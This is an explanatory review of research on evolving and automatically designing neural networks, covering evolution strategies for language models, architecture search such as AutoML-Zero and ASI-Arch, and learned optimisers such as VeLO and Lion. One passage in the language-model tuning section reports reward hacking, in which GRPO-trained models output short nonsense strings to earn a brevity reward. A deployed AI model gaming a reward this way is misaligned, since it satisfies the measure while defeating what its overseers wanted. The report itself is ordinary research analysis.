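Some animals' genomes could in principle encode every neural connection directly. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold about $2 \times 10^8$ bits, and a complete table of the possible connections among its 302 neurons has only about $9 \times 10^4$ entries. The human genome is roughly ten times larger than the worm's, but the human cortex has about $10^{10}$ neurons. Listing its connections would take at least $10^{15}$ bits, five or six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, a coauthor, named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in 2019.

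Learning supplies some of the missing information, so the genome does not need to specify an adult brain. But spiders build webs soon after they hatch and whales can swim almost immediately after birth, so a genome must be able to describe circuits that already work. It presumably does this with wiring rules, such as connecting cells according to the molecules on their surfaces.

Shuvaev and colleagues built an artificial version with two networks, a large one that does the task and a small one that serves as its genome. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label, and the small network takes two labels and returns the weight between those neurons, much as HyperNEAT does with coordinates. The large network trains briefly on the task. The small network then trains to reproduce the resulting weights, and its imperfect copy becomes the large network's new starting point. In the digit-recognition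 experiment, the researchers repeated this cycle 500 times, then tested how well a newly generated network performed before it had any training of its own.

| Task | Size of network relative to genome | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
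| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

An untrained network with random weights gets 10% on either task. In the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million weights kept nearly all its skill when its genome was 492 times smaller, and still played very well at about 3,500 times. The network for a simulated running animal could be compressed only 4.9 times at a comparable level of skill. These ratios are all far from that of the human cortex. The smallest possible genome in this scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might compress much further, but the experiments did not test networks close to the size of a cortex.

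The skills carried over to new tasks unevenly. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed later learning on pictures of clothes. One trained on the colour photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, though it contained 92 times fewer numbers. Most of the benefit seems to come from the early layers, which pick out general features of images. Passing on only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. The running animal adapted to 50% stronger gravity much faster from a compressed genome than from a direct copy of the trained weights. Compression had apparently removed odd gaits, such as sliding along on its back, that earned reward only under the original conditions.

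The experiment has two limitations for Clune's purposes. The genome gave the photograph classifier a better start, but the classifier then learned no faster than an ordinary network at the same level, whereas an outer loop is supposed to produce better learners. The researchers also trained both networks by gradient descent and copied learned weights back into the genome, which Darwinian evolution cannot do. The experiment is good evidence that a short genome can hold a useful skill, but it leaves open whether mutation and selection could find that genome.

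### Searching every weight

In 2017 two company laboratories instead searched directly over all the weights of deep networks. Researchers at OpenAI revived evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and reports that the method performed about as well as reinforcement learning in control tasks and games, including Atari games, although it needed more experience. A group at Uber AI Labs that included Clune tried a simpler genetic algorithm, which makes mutated copies of the better networks and drops the worse ones. The group got encouraging results with networks of up to about four million weights, again partly on Atari games.

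An evolution strategy keeps one current network with weights $\theta$. At each step it makes $N$ copies and adds different random noise $\sigma\varepsilon_n$ to the weights of each, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. It runs every copy on the task, records the rewards $R_n$, and updates the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If a weight went up in a copy that scored 3 and down by the same amount in a copy that scored 1, the sum increases that weight. The method doesn't require knowing how the reward depends on the weights, so it works even when no gradient exists, for example when the only signal is whether a final answer was right.

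The difficulty is that every copy changes all the weights at once, and its single score cannot reveal which changes helped. Suppose that for small changes the reward is roughly a straight-line function of the weights, with gradient $g$, and that the program subtracts the average reward first. Each copy then contributes $(g\cdot\varepsilon_n)\,\varepsilon_n$ to the average. The expected value of this is exactly $g$, the best direction to move. But each contribution also points partly in random directions, and with $d$ weights there are $d$ directions for the error to spread into. After averaging over $N$ copies,

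$$\frac{\text{length of the error}}{\text{length of } g} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

For four million weights and 10,000 copies, the error is about 20 times as long as the signal. For seven billion weights and 30 copies, it is about 15,000 times as long. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

A noise vector with $d$ components, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so noise that barely disturbs a small network can move a large one far from where it started. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that $\sigma$ has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ to guarantee a sensible update. Keeping the noise vector the same length while going from four million weights to seven billion already requires making $\sigma$ about 42 times smaller. If $\sigma$ shrinks fast enough, the expected update approaches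 the ordinary gradient. At this scale, an evolution strategy therefore behaves more like a way of estimating a gradient from scores alone than like natural selection.

### Tuning language models

The error formula makes it surprising that evolution strategies can tune large language models at all. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless did it with only 30 copies per step. They took seven models with between half a billion and eight billion weights and trained them on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, the two main reinforcement learning methods for language models, giving each method the same number of puzzle attempts. The percentages of puzzles solved for four of the models were:

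| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers per puzzle | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Across all seven models, evolution strategies added 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for this version of GRPO. The researchers used the same evolution strategies settings for every model but tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each.

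A likely explanation for the small population is that most of the random error does no harm. Moving the weights in a direction that does not affect the answers does not change the reward, so the formula should count only the directions the reward depends on, which may be very few compared with seven billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest something similar but have not tested it. They also note that reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every word, while an evolution strategy draws its noise once per copy and each copy then answers without further randomness, which makes its score more reliable.

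In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded a model only for giving short answers. GRPO sometimes learned to output short strings of nonsense symbols, unless they added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Evolution strategies never did this, even with no penalty. The researchers suggest this is because an evolution strategy rewards a whole neighbourhood of similar models, and a trick that depends on exact weights tends to fail in models with slightly different weights. Four runs on one simple reward are weak evidence that the method resists cheating in general.

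Sarkar and colleagues made the method much faster. Giving each copy its own noise normally means generating and storing a random number for every weight. Their algorithm, EGGROLL, builds the noise for a matrix of weights from two much thinner random matrices:

$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\,AB^{\top}$$

With $r = 1$, the noise for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The computer can also do the large multiplication by the original weights for all copies together, then add a correction for each copy that takes little computation. For models with billions of weights and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster, reaching up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. The combined update can still change the weights in any direction because it adds up many different simple patterns.

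On Countdown, a language model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. A model with 14 billion weights was also trained with EGGROLL, on mathematics problems for 12 hours on 32 processors. Its score rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one, but only from 11% to 13% on the harder HMMT. This model has no GRPO result for comparison because GRPO needed too much memory.

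EGGROLL's advantage over reinforcement learning depends on the model and on how well the reinforcement learning baseline uses the hardware. Sarkar and colleagues ran the Countdown tests on RWKV, a recurrent design they chose partly because it leaves memory free for more copies. When they tuned Qwen models, which use the more common Transformer design, EGGROLL only roughly matched GRPO.

In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) found that, under a linear approximation, such simple noise adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance for a matrix 4,096 wide. They also introduced a version of EGGROLL that needs one evaluation per noise direction instead of two. Given equal time, it did better than the original in 11 of 14 tuning experiments, with models of up to 14 billion weights, and was never significantly worse.

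All these language models had already learned from huge amounts of text by gradient descent. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 31% of the puzzles before any evolution. If the explanation for the small population is right, starting from a trained model also makes the search far easier, because useful skills are already close to the starting weights. These results are much weaker evidence for Clune's proposal than evolving a capable model from scratch would be. People also chose the architecture, the update formula and the tasks, so evolution found only the weights, the one part that ordinary training already learns. Researchers have come closer to the proposal by using evolution in the outer loop, to search for architectures and to train learned optimisers such as VeLO.

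### Starting from random weights

Sarkar and colleagues trained some networks from scratch. Across 16 simulated environments, EGGROLL did better than the 2017 OpenAI method in seven, about as well in seven and worse in two. The networks were small, with three layers and 256 units in each hidden layer, and each learned a single environment that people had designed.

They also trained a small language model from random weights to predict text one character at a time. The model was a six-layer recurrent network with 8-bit integer weights and no smooth functions for gradient descent to work with. With 1,048,576 copies per step on a single graphics processor, it reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better and pure guessing over all byte values would score 8. A Transformer of the same depth and width, trained by gradient descent with the same amount of text per step, reached 3.58.

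The result is encouraging for evolution, but the comparison favoured it because the Transformer learned by plain gradient descent, without refinements such as Adam that normally help Transformers a great deal. Both scores are also poor for a language model, and the evolved network used about 180 times as many processor-hours. That extra computation did produce a better result from the same data, which could be a good trade if text runs short before computing power does. Small populations did much worse here, including a population of two, which other researchers have used to tune trained language models.

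## Architecture search from AutoML-Zero to language-model agents

NEAT evolved the wiring of small networks one connection at a time. Modern networks have too many connections for that, so neural architecture search usually works with larger pieces, such as whole layers, and uses gradient descent to train the weights. Architecture search produced record-holding image classifiers, which Clune cited in 2019 as evidence that learned designs were replacing hand-made ones.

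Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide architecture search into three design choices: the search space, which is the set of architectures the program may consider; the search method, which decides which of them to try next; and the evaluation method, which scores each one. The obvious way to score an architecture is to train it fully, which took the earliest projects thousands of processor-days. Later methods stopped training early or let all candidates share one set of weights. These shortcuts reduce computation by a factor of ten to a thousand, but the scores are less reliable.

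### AmoebaNet

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved an image classifier called AmoebaNet. They took their search space from an earlier project, whose designers had fixed the overall plan of the network as a stack of repeated modules called cells. Evolution had to design only two cells, one that preserves the size of the image and one that precedes each reduction in size. Each cell consists of five combinations. In each combination, the program picks two earlier outputs, applies one of eight standard operations (such as a convolution) to each, and adds the results. The first combination has two outputs to pick from and the fifth has six, so the number of ways to fill in both cells is

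$$\left(\prod_{k=2}^{6}(8k)^2\right)^2 \approx 3\times 10^{29}$$

although many of these describe the same network. The search ran as follows:

1. Train 100 random architectures and record their accuracy.
2. Pick 25 members of the population at random and make the most accurate one the parent.
3. Copy the parent and make one small random change, either connecting an input to a different earlier output or replacing an operation.
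4. Train the copy briefly, score it on images held back from training, and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest member, and go back to step 2.

Earlier versions of this algorithm removed the worst member of a sample instead of the oldest. Because training is partly random, an architecture that scored well by luck could then stay in the population for the whole experiment. Removing the oldest member means that a design lasts only if its descendants also score well.

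Each experiment trained 20,000 small networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using 450 graphics processors for about a week. The researchers then chose a larger number of cells and filters by hand and trained the enlarged network on ImageNet, where it set a record of 83.9% accuracy. The cells therefore also worked on larger pictures and many more categories. In five runs of each method, evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar final accuracy, and both beat random search. The evolved networks needed less computation to run than those found by reinforcement learning.

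In "The Evolved Transformer" (2019), So, Liang and Le used evolutionary search to look for a better version of the Transformer, the attention-based design that came to dominate language modelling. To save computation, they stopped training any candidate that failed to reach a minimum accuracy, which they called a hurdle. The evolved design did not replace the original Transformer.

### Random search as a rival

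A record score could be due to either the search method or the search space. Li and Talwalkar tested this by giving random search a fair amount of computation, which earlier comparisons often had not done. With early stopping, random search reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method. The two were also nearly equal on a standard text-prediction test. DARTS, another leading method, did better than this version of random search. When the random candidates shared weights, random search roughly matched DARTS on CIFAR-10 and set a new record for architecture search on the text test. They also examined 12 recent conference papers on new search methods and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

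In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods on five image datasets with the average of eight architectures drawn at random from the same search space, without selecting among them. The search did worse than the random average in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and its largest advantage was 2.9%. They then fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space. Accuracy ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%, so any search method could improve little on a random choice. Replacing the available operations with a deliberately poor set lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points, whereas better training tricks raised it by more than three points.

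Small differences between architectures are also hard to measure. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 architectures with different random seeds, about a quarter of all pairs changed order in the ranking. Changing the number of cells reordered pairs about as often, which is a problem for any method that selects the best small networks and then enlarges them.

This evidence is strong for the search spaces it covers. But people had designed those spaces to contain many good networks, so much of what looked like automated discovery came from human knowledge about how to stack cells and train them. The AmoebaNet comparison shows that evolution can add something within such a space, but it doesn't show that evolution could have found the space itself.

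### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched a space that people had not filled with good answers. It evolved whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, so the search covered the learning rule as well as the architecture. Each candidate is a short program with three functions that work on a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. Setup runs once. For each training example, Predict then writes an answer, and Learn receives the correct answer and may change the memory. After training, the system scores the program by running Predict alone on new examples.

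In the main experiments, all three functions start empty. Mutations insert or remove an instruction, change one of its arguments, or randomise a whole function. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations taught before calculus, such as multiplying a vector by a matrix. The list leaves out derivatives, so any use of gradients has to evolve.

Good programs are extremely rare in this space. When the task was to fit a linear relationship, only about one random program in $10^7$ matched ordinary gradient descent, even after the researchers had fixed the length of each function and removed unnecessary operations. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that problem, and its advantage grew on harder problems. When a small two-layer neural network generated the data, random search found no good programs.

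Evolution did solve the two-layer problem, again with restricted operations and lengths. If all the data came from a single such network, the evolved program simply contained that network's weights. With 100 different networks to imitate, no fixed set of weights would do, and evolution produced a program that learns them. For an input $x$, it predicts $u\cdot\max(0, Mx)$, and after each example with error $e$ it makes the changes

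$$M \leftarrow M + \eta e\,(u\odot h)\,x^{\top}, \qquad u \leftarrow u + \eta e\,h$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $h$ is 1 for each active hidden unit and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The change to $M$ is exactly gradient descent by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients through several layers. The change to $u$ only approximates gradient descent, because the evolved rule uses 1 for each active unit and the true gradient uses how active the unit was.

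The researchers then allowed the long list of operations and switched the task to telling apart pairs of CIFAR-10 categories and pairs of handwritten digits. They ran 10,000 processes, generally for five days. Each processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, partly because the system recognised duplicates and used hurdles like those of the Evolved Transformer. Even at the lower speed, a five-day experiment would cover about nine trillion programs, including duplicates.

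In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of categories that the search had not used. The best one scored 84.1% on full-size CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network tuned with equal computation. It also beat the network on three other image datasets. Evolution rediscovered several known techniques, including adding noise to the input, scaling every gradient to the same length and combining the weights from all stages of training. When training time was short, all 30 runs evolved a step size that shrinks during training, compared with 3 of 30 runs when training was longer.

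The search fell well short of modern machine learning. Its programs handled one example at a time and had no loops, so they could not express convolution or batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activity using many examples at once. To produce a deeper network, the search would have had to evolve each layer separately. People also had to read and partly rewrite the evolved code before it worked well on new tasks, because some expressions happened to produce settings that suited only the original tasks.

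Real and colleagues answered the random-search criticism, since the results in their space clearly depended on the search method. But with this much freedom, more than a million processor-hours of search produced something only slightly better than a two-layer network, while a week of search in a well-designed space had produced the best image classifier in the world.

### ASI-Arch

Language models offer a way around this trade-off. They can write programs in an unrestricted space, and most of what they write is sensible because they have learned from human code and papers. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used them this way in a system called ASI-Arch. An early version of the paper presented the system as artificial superintelligence for AI research, but the revised version describes it more modestly as a system for AI-driven AI research.

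The system looked for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every piece of a text with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, while linear attention needs computation only in proportion to the length. People gave the system an existing design to improve, DeltaNet, and about 150 notes from roughly 100 research papers. In each cycle, a language model read some of the notes and the records of earlier designs, then proposed a change and wrote the code. The system trained the new network, and a language model analysed the result for later cycles.

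| Size of network | Training text | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| 340 million weights | 1 billion tokens | about 150 | 105 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 15 billion tokens | 5 | |

The project took about 20,000 processor-hours. The best of the five large networks averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, 0.97 points above DeltaNet, while the human-designed Mamba2 beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. The system also turned its findings into general rules and applied them to three other kinds of network, each with 340 million weights. Those networks gained 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points.

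The search had used eight of the 14 tests to choose among designs. The best network beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those eight but by only 0.25 on the other six. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, scored 0.58 points below plain DeltaNet in the same comparison, so the measurements may be too noisy to rank designs this close together. The five new networks also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory.

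The score that guided the search is another weak point. A third of it was a language model's opinion of each design's novelty, elegance and efficiency. That opinion carried more weight late in the search because, although designs were still improving on the measured tests, the scoring formula turned each further gain into a smaller increase in the score. The scale given to the language model used Gated DeltaNet as the reference for 10, the top mark, and DeltaNet as the reference for 5, but DeltaNet did better than Gated DeltaNet in the final tests.

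Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. That would also happen if every proposal had the same chance of success and the system learned nothing from earlier ones. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It compares two simple methods with elaborate systems that evolve programs using a language model. One method asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, without favouring the good ones. Both are competitive with the elaborate systems. The random-search criticism therefore applies again, except that the language model now supplies the human knowledge that used to be in the search space.

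ASI-Arch's records fit this reading. A language model traced 51.7% of the ideas in its designs to the human papers, 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments and 10.1% to original thinking. Among the 105 successful designs, it attributed only 6.6% of the ideas to original thinking. It traced 44.8% to earlier experiments, a higher share than in the other designs, which is some evidence that the system learned from its results.

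### AIRA and the searches of 2026

Work in 2026 compared searched designs with stronger baselines. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) searched for new ways to arrange existing kinds of layer, without using agents. Even with two kinds, a 32-layer model has $2^{32}$, or about four billion, possible arrangements. Composer tests small models and enlarges the best. At sizes from 350 million to 8 billion weights, its designs beat the architecture of Llama 3.2, Meta's openly released language model, by up to about 2% in average accuracy.

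Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, gave a similar task to language-model agents. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to explore arrangements of layers using models with only millions of weights. The researchers enlarged the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights, producing 14 architectures, some with Transformer layers and others with a mix of Transformer and Mamba layers. At 1 billion weights, they consistently beat both Llama 3.2 and the designs from Composer. On practical tasks, one Transformer design improved on Llama 3.2 by 2.4% and one mixed design by 3.8%.

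The agents of Pepe and colleagues surpassed human designs when arranging known layers. In the harder AIRA-Design task, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms and training programs. On two tests with long texts, their mechanisms came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote a training program that beat the best published score on a benchmark with a fixed time limit.

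Other researchers have started to automate the design of the search space, which had contributed so much to the results in 2019. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model writes a starting architecture and decides which parts of it may vary, and a conventional algorithm then searches the variations. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) lets an agent propose new designs or changes to earlier ones, but people still set the task, the hard constraints and the scoring method.

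### What has reached the leading models

Little of the design of today's leading models is publicly known to have come from automated search. Their developers keep most architectural details secret, and open models are mostly Transformers, a human-designed architecture published in 2017. One partial exception is NVIDIA's use of search to prune and replace blocks in its Nemotron models. Another is Swish, an activation function (the formula that turns a unit's input into its output) that an automated search found in 2017. Llama models use a version of it, but people had already proposed the same function.

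Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude, because a laboratory that found a much better architecture by search would have good reason not to publish it. The published searches also train their networks with far less compute than leading models use. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token, training one of ASI-Arch's largest networks took about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about four million times less than Grok 4. Nobody has publicly shown that a gain of a point or two at that size holds at the scale of a leading model.

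## VeLO and learned plasticity rules

AutoML-Zero had to rediscover gradient descent before it could improve on it. Most researchers who automate the search for better learning rules skip that step. Some calculate the gradient in the usual way and train a second network, a learned optimiser, to turn it into changes to the weights. Others build a plasticity rule into the network, so that each connection strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, roughly as synapses in a brain do.

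### A network that trains other networks

Hand-written optimisers are short formulas. Plain gradient descent uses only the latest gradient, while momentum smooths out noise by using a running average of recent ones. Adam, the usual choice for most of the past decade, also divides that average by the typical size of each weight's gradients, so that all the weights change at a similar rate.

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the formula with a small recurrent network $g$:

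$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g(\nabla f(\theta_t),\, h_t;\, \phi)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network being trained, $h_t$ for the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients, and $\phi$ for the optimiser's own weights. A separate copy of the optimiser handles each weight in $\theta$. The copies have their own memories but share the same $\phi$, so the optimiser can stay tiny (two layers of 20 units) however large the trained network is. In the outer loop, the researchers ran the optimiser on a task, added up the losses along the way, and used gradient descent to adjust $\phi$ to reduce the total.

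They trained one such optimiser on a digit classifier with 20 hidden units, for runs of 100 steps. On new runs it reduced the loss faster than Adam and three other standard methods, even though they had tuned those methods' step sizes. It was still faster when they ran it for 200 steps, doubled the number of hidden units or added a second layer. But when they changed the classifier's activation function from a smooth S-shaped curve to ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the learned optimiser stopped working, whereas Adam works with both functions.

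### VeLO

One remedy is to train the optimiser on many more kinds of network. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) did this at Google in *VeLO*, on a larger scale than anyone had tried before.

VeLO, short for versatile learned optimiser, has two levels. The upper level is a recurrent network with 512 units, which runs once per training step for each weight matrix. Its inputs are summary statistics, such as the average weight and running averages of the gradients, along with the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the weights of a much smaller network with four units per layer. That small network runs once for every weight and uses information about that weight's gradients to output the change to make to it. Most of the computation therefore happens once per matrix, which takes far less compute than doing it once per weight.

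A program written by the researchers generated the training tasks by randomly choosing a type of network, a data set, a loss, a width, a depth and an activation function. The network types included image classifiers, Transformers, recurrent networks, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, and other learned optimisers. The program also altered some tasks, for example by lowering the numerical precision. The outer loop used evolution strategies to estimate how to change $\phi$ to minimise the loss at the end of each run.

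Training VeLO took roughly 4,000 TPU-months, with between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips running for about four weeks. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) estimate in *Celo2* that this was about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3, which would be around $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

On all 83 small test tasks, VeLO reached a given loss in fewer steps than Adam with a tuned step size, and on about half it was more than four times faster. A single run of VeLO also beat NAdamW, a flexible relative of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks, although the researchers had tried 1,000 settings of NAdamW on each task. VeLO had learned to start with small steps and to shrink them again towards the end, as experienced engineers do. Metz and colleagues said that VeLO needed no tuning, since the user supplies only the planned number of steps.

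They also reported where VeLO failed. It did worse than tuned optimizers on networks with more than about 500 million weights, and it was unstable on a language model with eight billion. Its results got worse on runs of more than 200,000 steps. It often did badly when it took over training of a partly trained network. In reinforcement learning, it did worse than Adam at training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and in one version the robot only learned to stand still.

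### The 2023 re-test

Training VeLO took a huge amount of computation, which is justified only if the optimiser later saves more than that on tasks unlike its training tasks. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested this on four tasks from a standard benchmark for optimisers: classifying photographs, predicting properties of molecules, predicting clicks on adverts and reconstructing MRI scans. They compared VeLO with five hand-written optimisers at default settings.

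They set the target for each task at the best typical result that any optimiser had reached after 75% of the allowed time, then measured how long each optimiser took to reach it. An optimiser scored 1 if it was always the fastest and 0 if it never came close. They scored performance on the training data and on separate validation data, and measured speed in both clock time and steps.

| Optimiser | Training, by time | Training, by steps | Validation, by time | Validation, by steps |
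|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| VeLO, set for the full run | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, set for a run 25% shorter | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Momentum (two versions) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

VeLO's outer loop optimised for low training loss, but untuned Adam easily beat VeLO on that measure. VeLO did better on validation data. Rezk and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting. On several of these tasks, fitting the training data too closely worsens results on new data, and VeLO takes fewer steps in the same time because each step is slower. The slower steps can't explain why the short-run version of VeLO also led on validation data when every optimiser took the same number of steps, but its poorer fit to the training data might.

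The re-test also found that the planned number of steps matters a great deal. On the advert task, VeLO reached the training target only when the researchers set it for the shorter run. On the molecule task, it reached the target only when they set it for the full run. This does refute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, but it seems a little harsh as a comparison, because Adam's step-size schedule needs a planned length too. (In the re-test, that schedule lasted for 75% of the planned run, so the version of VeLO set for a shorter run is probably the fairer one to compare with Adam.)

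With only four tasks, one missed deadline can change a score a lot. The re-test is good evidence that VeLO does not train unfamiliar networks faster than Adam, but much weaker evidence that the networks it trains are worse.

### Lion, a rule short enough to read

A group at Google that included Real, who had led the work on AmoebaNet and AutoML-Zero, searched for an optimiser in the form of a program. The result, which Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, called Lion, fits in three lines. For a weight $w$ with gradient $g$ and a running average $m$ of past gradients, it does the following:

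$$u = \text{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g)$$
$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,(u + \lambda w)$$
$$m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

The sign function keeps only the direction, so every weight moves by exactly $\alpha$ at every step, apart from the small term $\lambda w$, which pulls weights towards zero. If $m$ is 0.2 and the latest gradient is −1, the sum is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08, so $u$ is 1 and the weight goes down, even though the latest gradient alone would have pushed it up. Lion stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two.

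The search started from AdamW, a version of Adam that also pulls weights towards zero, and mutated it using 45 common mathematical functions. It used the same evolutionary algorithm as AmoebaNet. Each candidate trained a small network for at most 20 minutes on one chip. The whole project took about 3,000 TPU-days (100 TPU-months) on older chips than VeLO's. Starting from AdamW helped a lot, since the best of two million random programs the researchers tried was far worse than AdamW.

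Chen and colleagues then did much of the work themselves. The winning program still contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a step that clipped large gradients. They found that none of these made a difference, removed them, and rewrote the rest more simply. They also had to address what they call meta-overfitting, in which programs keep improving on the small search tasks while getting worse on larger ones. This began early in half of 50 searches. To counter it, they passed promising programs through a series of tests, each about ten times larger than the one before.

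Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one vision Transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%, although the gain shrank to 0.65 points when the researchers varied the training pictures more heavily. Language models with up to 7.5 billion weights predicted text no better when trained with Lion than with a hand-written optimiser, but they did slightly better on tests that gave them one example of a task. Google has used Lion to train a model for its search adverts. Unlike VeLO, Lion requires the user to choose the step size.

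*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) offers some support for Lion's main idea. Its separate evolutionary search also arrived at sign-based updates, though it kept some of Adam's scaling and its training runs lasted only 500 steps. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) points out that program search is harder to use in reinforcement learning, because Lion's search needed about 30,000 evaluations and each one would require a computationally demanding simulation. The reinforcement learning rule DiscoRL is a neural network instead of a readable program.

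### Learned optimisers for a few GPU-hours

After VeLO, researchers trained learned optimisers with far less compute, mainly by giving them less to learn. Celo, from 2025, took 24 GPU-hours to train, and its successor Celo2 took 4.5. VeLO had taken about 650,000 times as many chip-hours as Celo2, though on different chips.

Celo2 is a small network that computes a change for each weight. A fixed formula then rescales these changes, so the network learns only their pattern and the user chooses their size. Moudgil and colleagues also added a step that evens out how strongly an update acts in different directions, taken from Muon, a hand-written optimiser from 2024. They trained Celo2 on four tasks with pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. It then did better than AdamW and VeLO at training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than anything in its own training.

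*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) kept Celo2's design and improved how the outer loop trains it. This training took under seven GPU-hours. The resulting optimizer beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. On ImageNet, it trained a vision Transformer to 76.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for AdamW, but needed more heavily varied training images to do so.

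In October 2026, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, reduced the cost to 0.87 GPU-hours. Their optimiser stores average gradients from separate stretches of the past, such as the latest step, the two before that and the four before those. For each small group of weights, a network with about 37,000 weights of its own decides how much each average should count. Across 12 unfamiliar tasks, the average gains over Adam with standard settings were as follows:

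| Optimiser | Average gain over standard Adam |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' optimiser | 5.3% |
| VeLO | 4.5% |
| Momentum, tuned for each task | 3.7% |
| Adam, tuned for each task | 2.9% |
| Celo2 | −6.0% |

VeLO still does well here, on small models that resemble its training tasks. Celo2's poor score is probably due to its step size, since Choi and colleagues used the recommended settings without tuning them for each task. They used Adam instead of their own optimiser for some layers of the language models.

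They also report that it carries over to BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, where it and Adam both finished with a loss of 7.41. A version of BERT about 25 times smaller reached 3.46 in the same study, so neither optimiser seems to have trained the large model properly, and the tie is little evidence that it carries over.

### Agents that rewrite an optimiser

Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, used language-model agents to design a learned optimiser. Their optimisers do black-box optimisation rather than neural network training. They search for the lowest value of a function by trying out inputs, without a gradient. A neural network controls the search, for example by setting the size of the next mutations.

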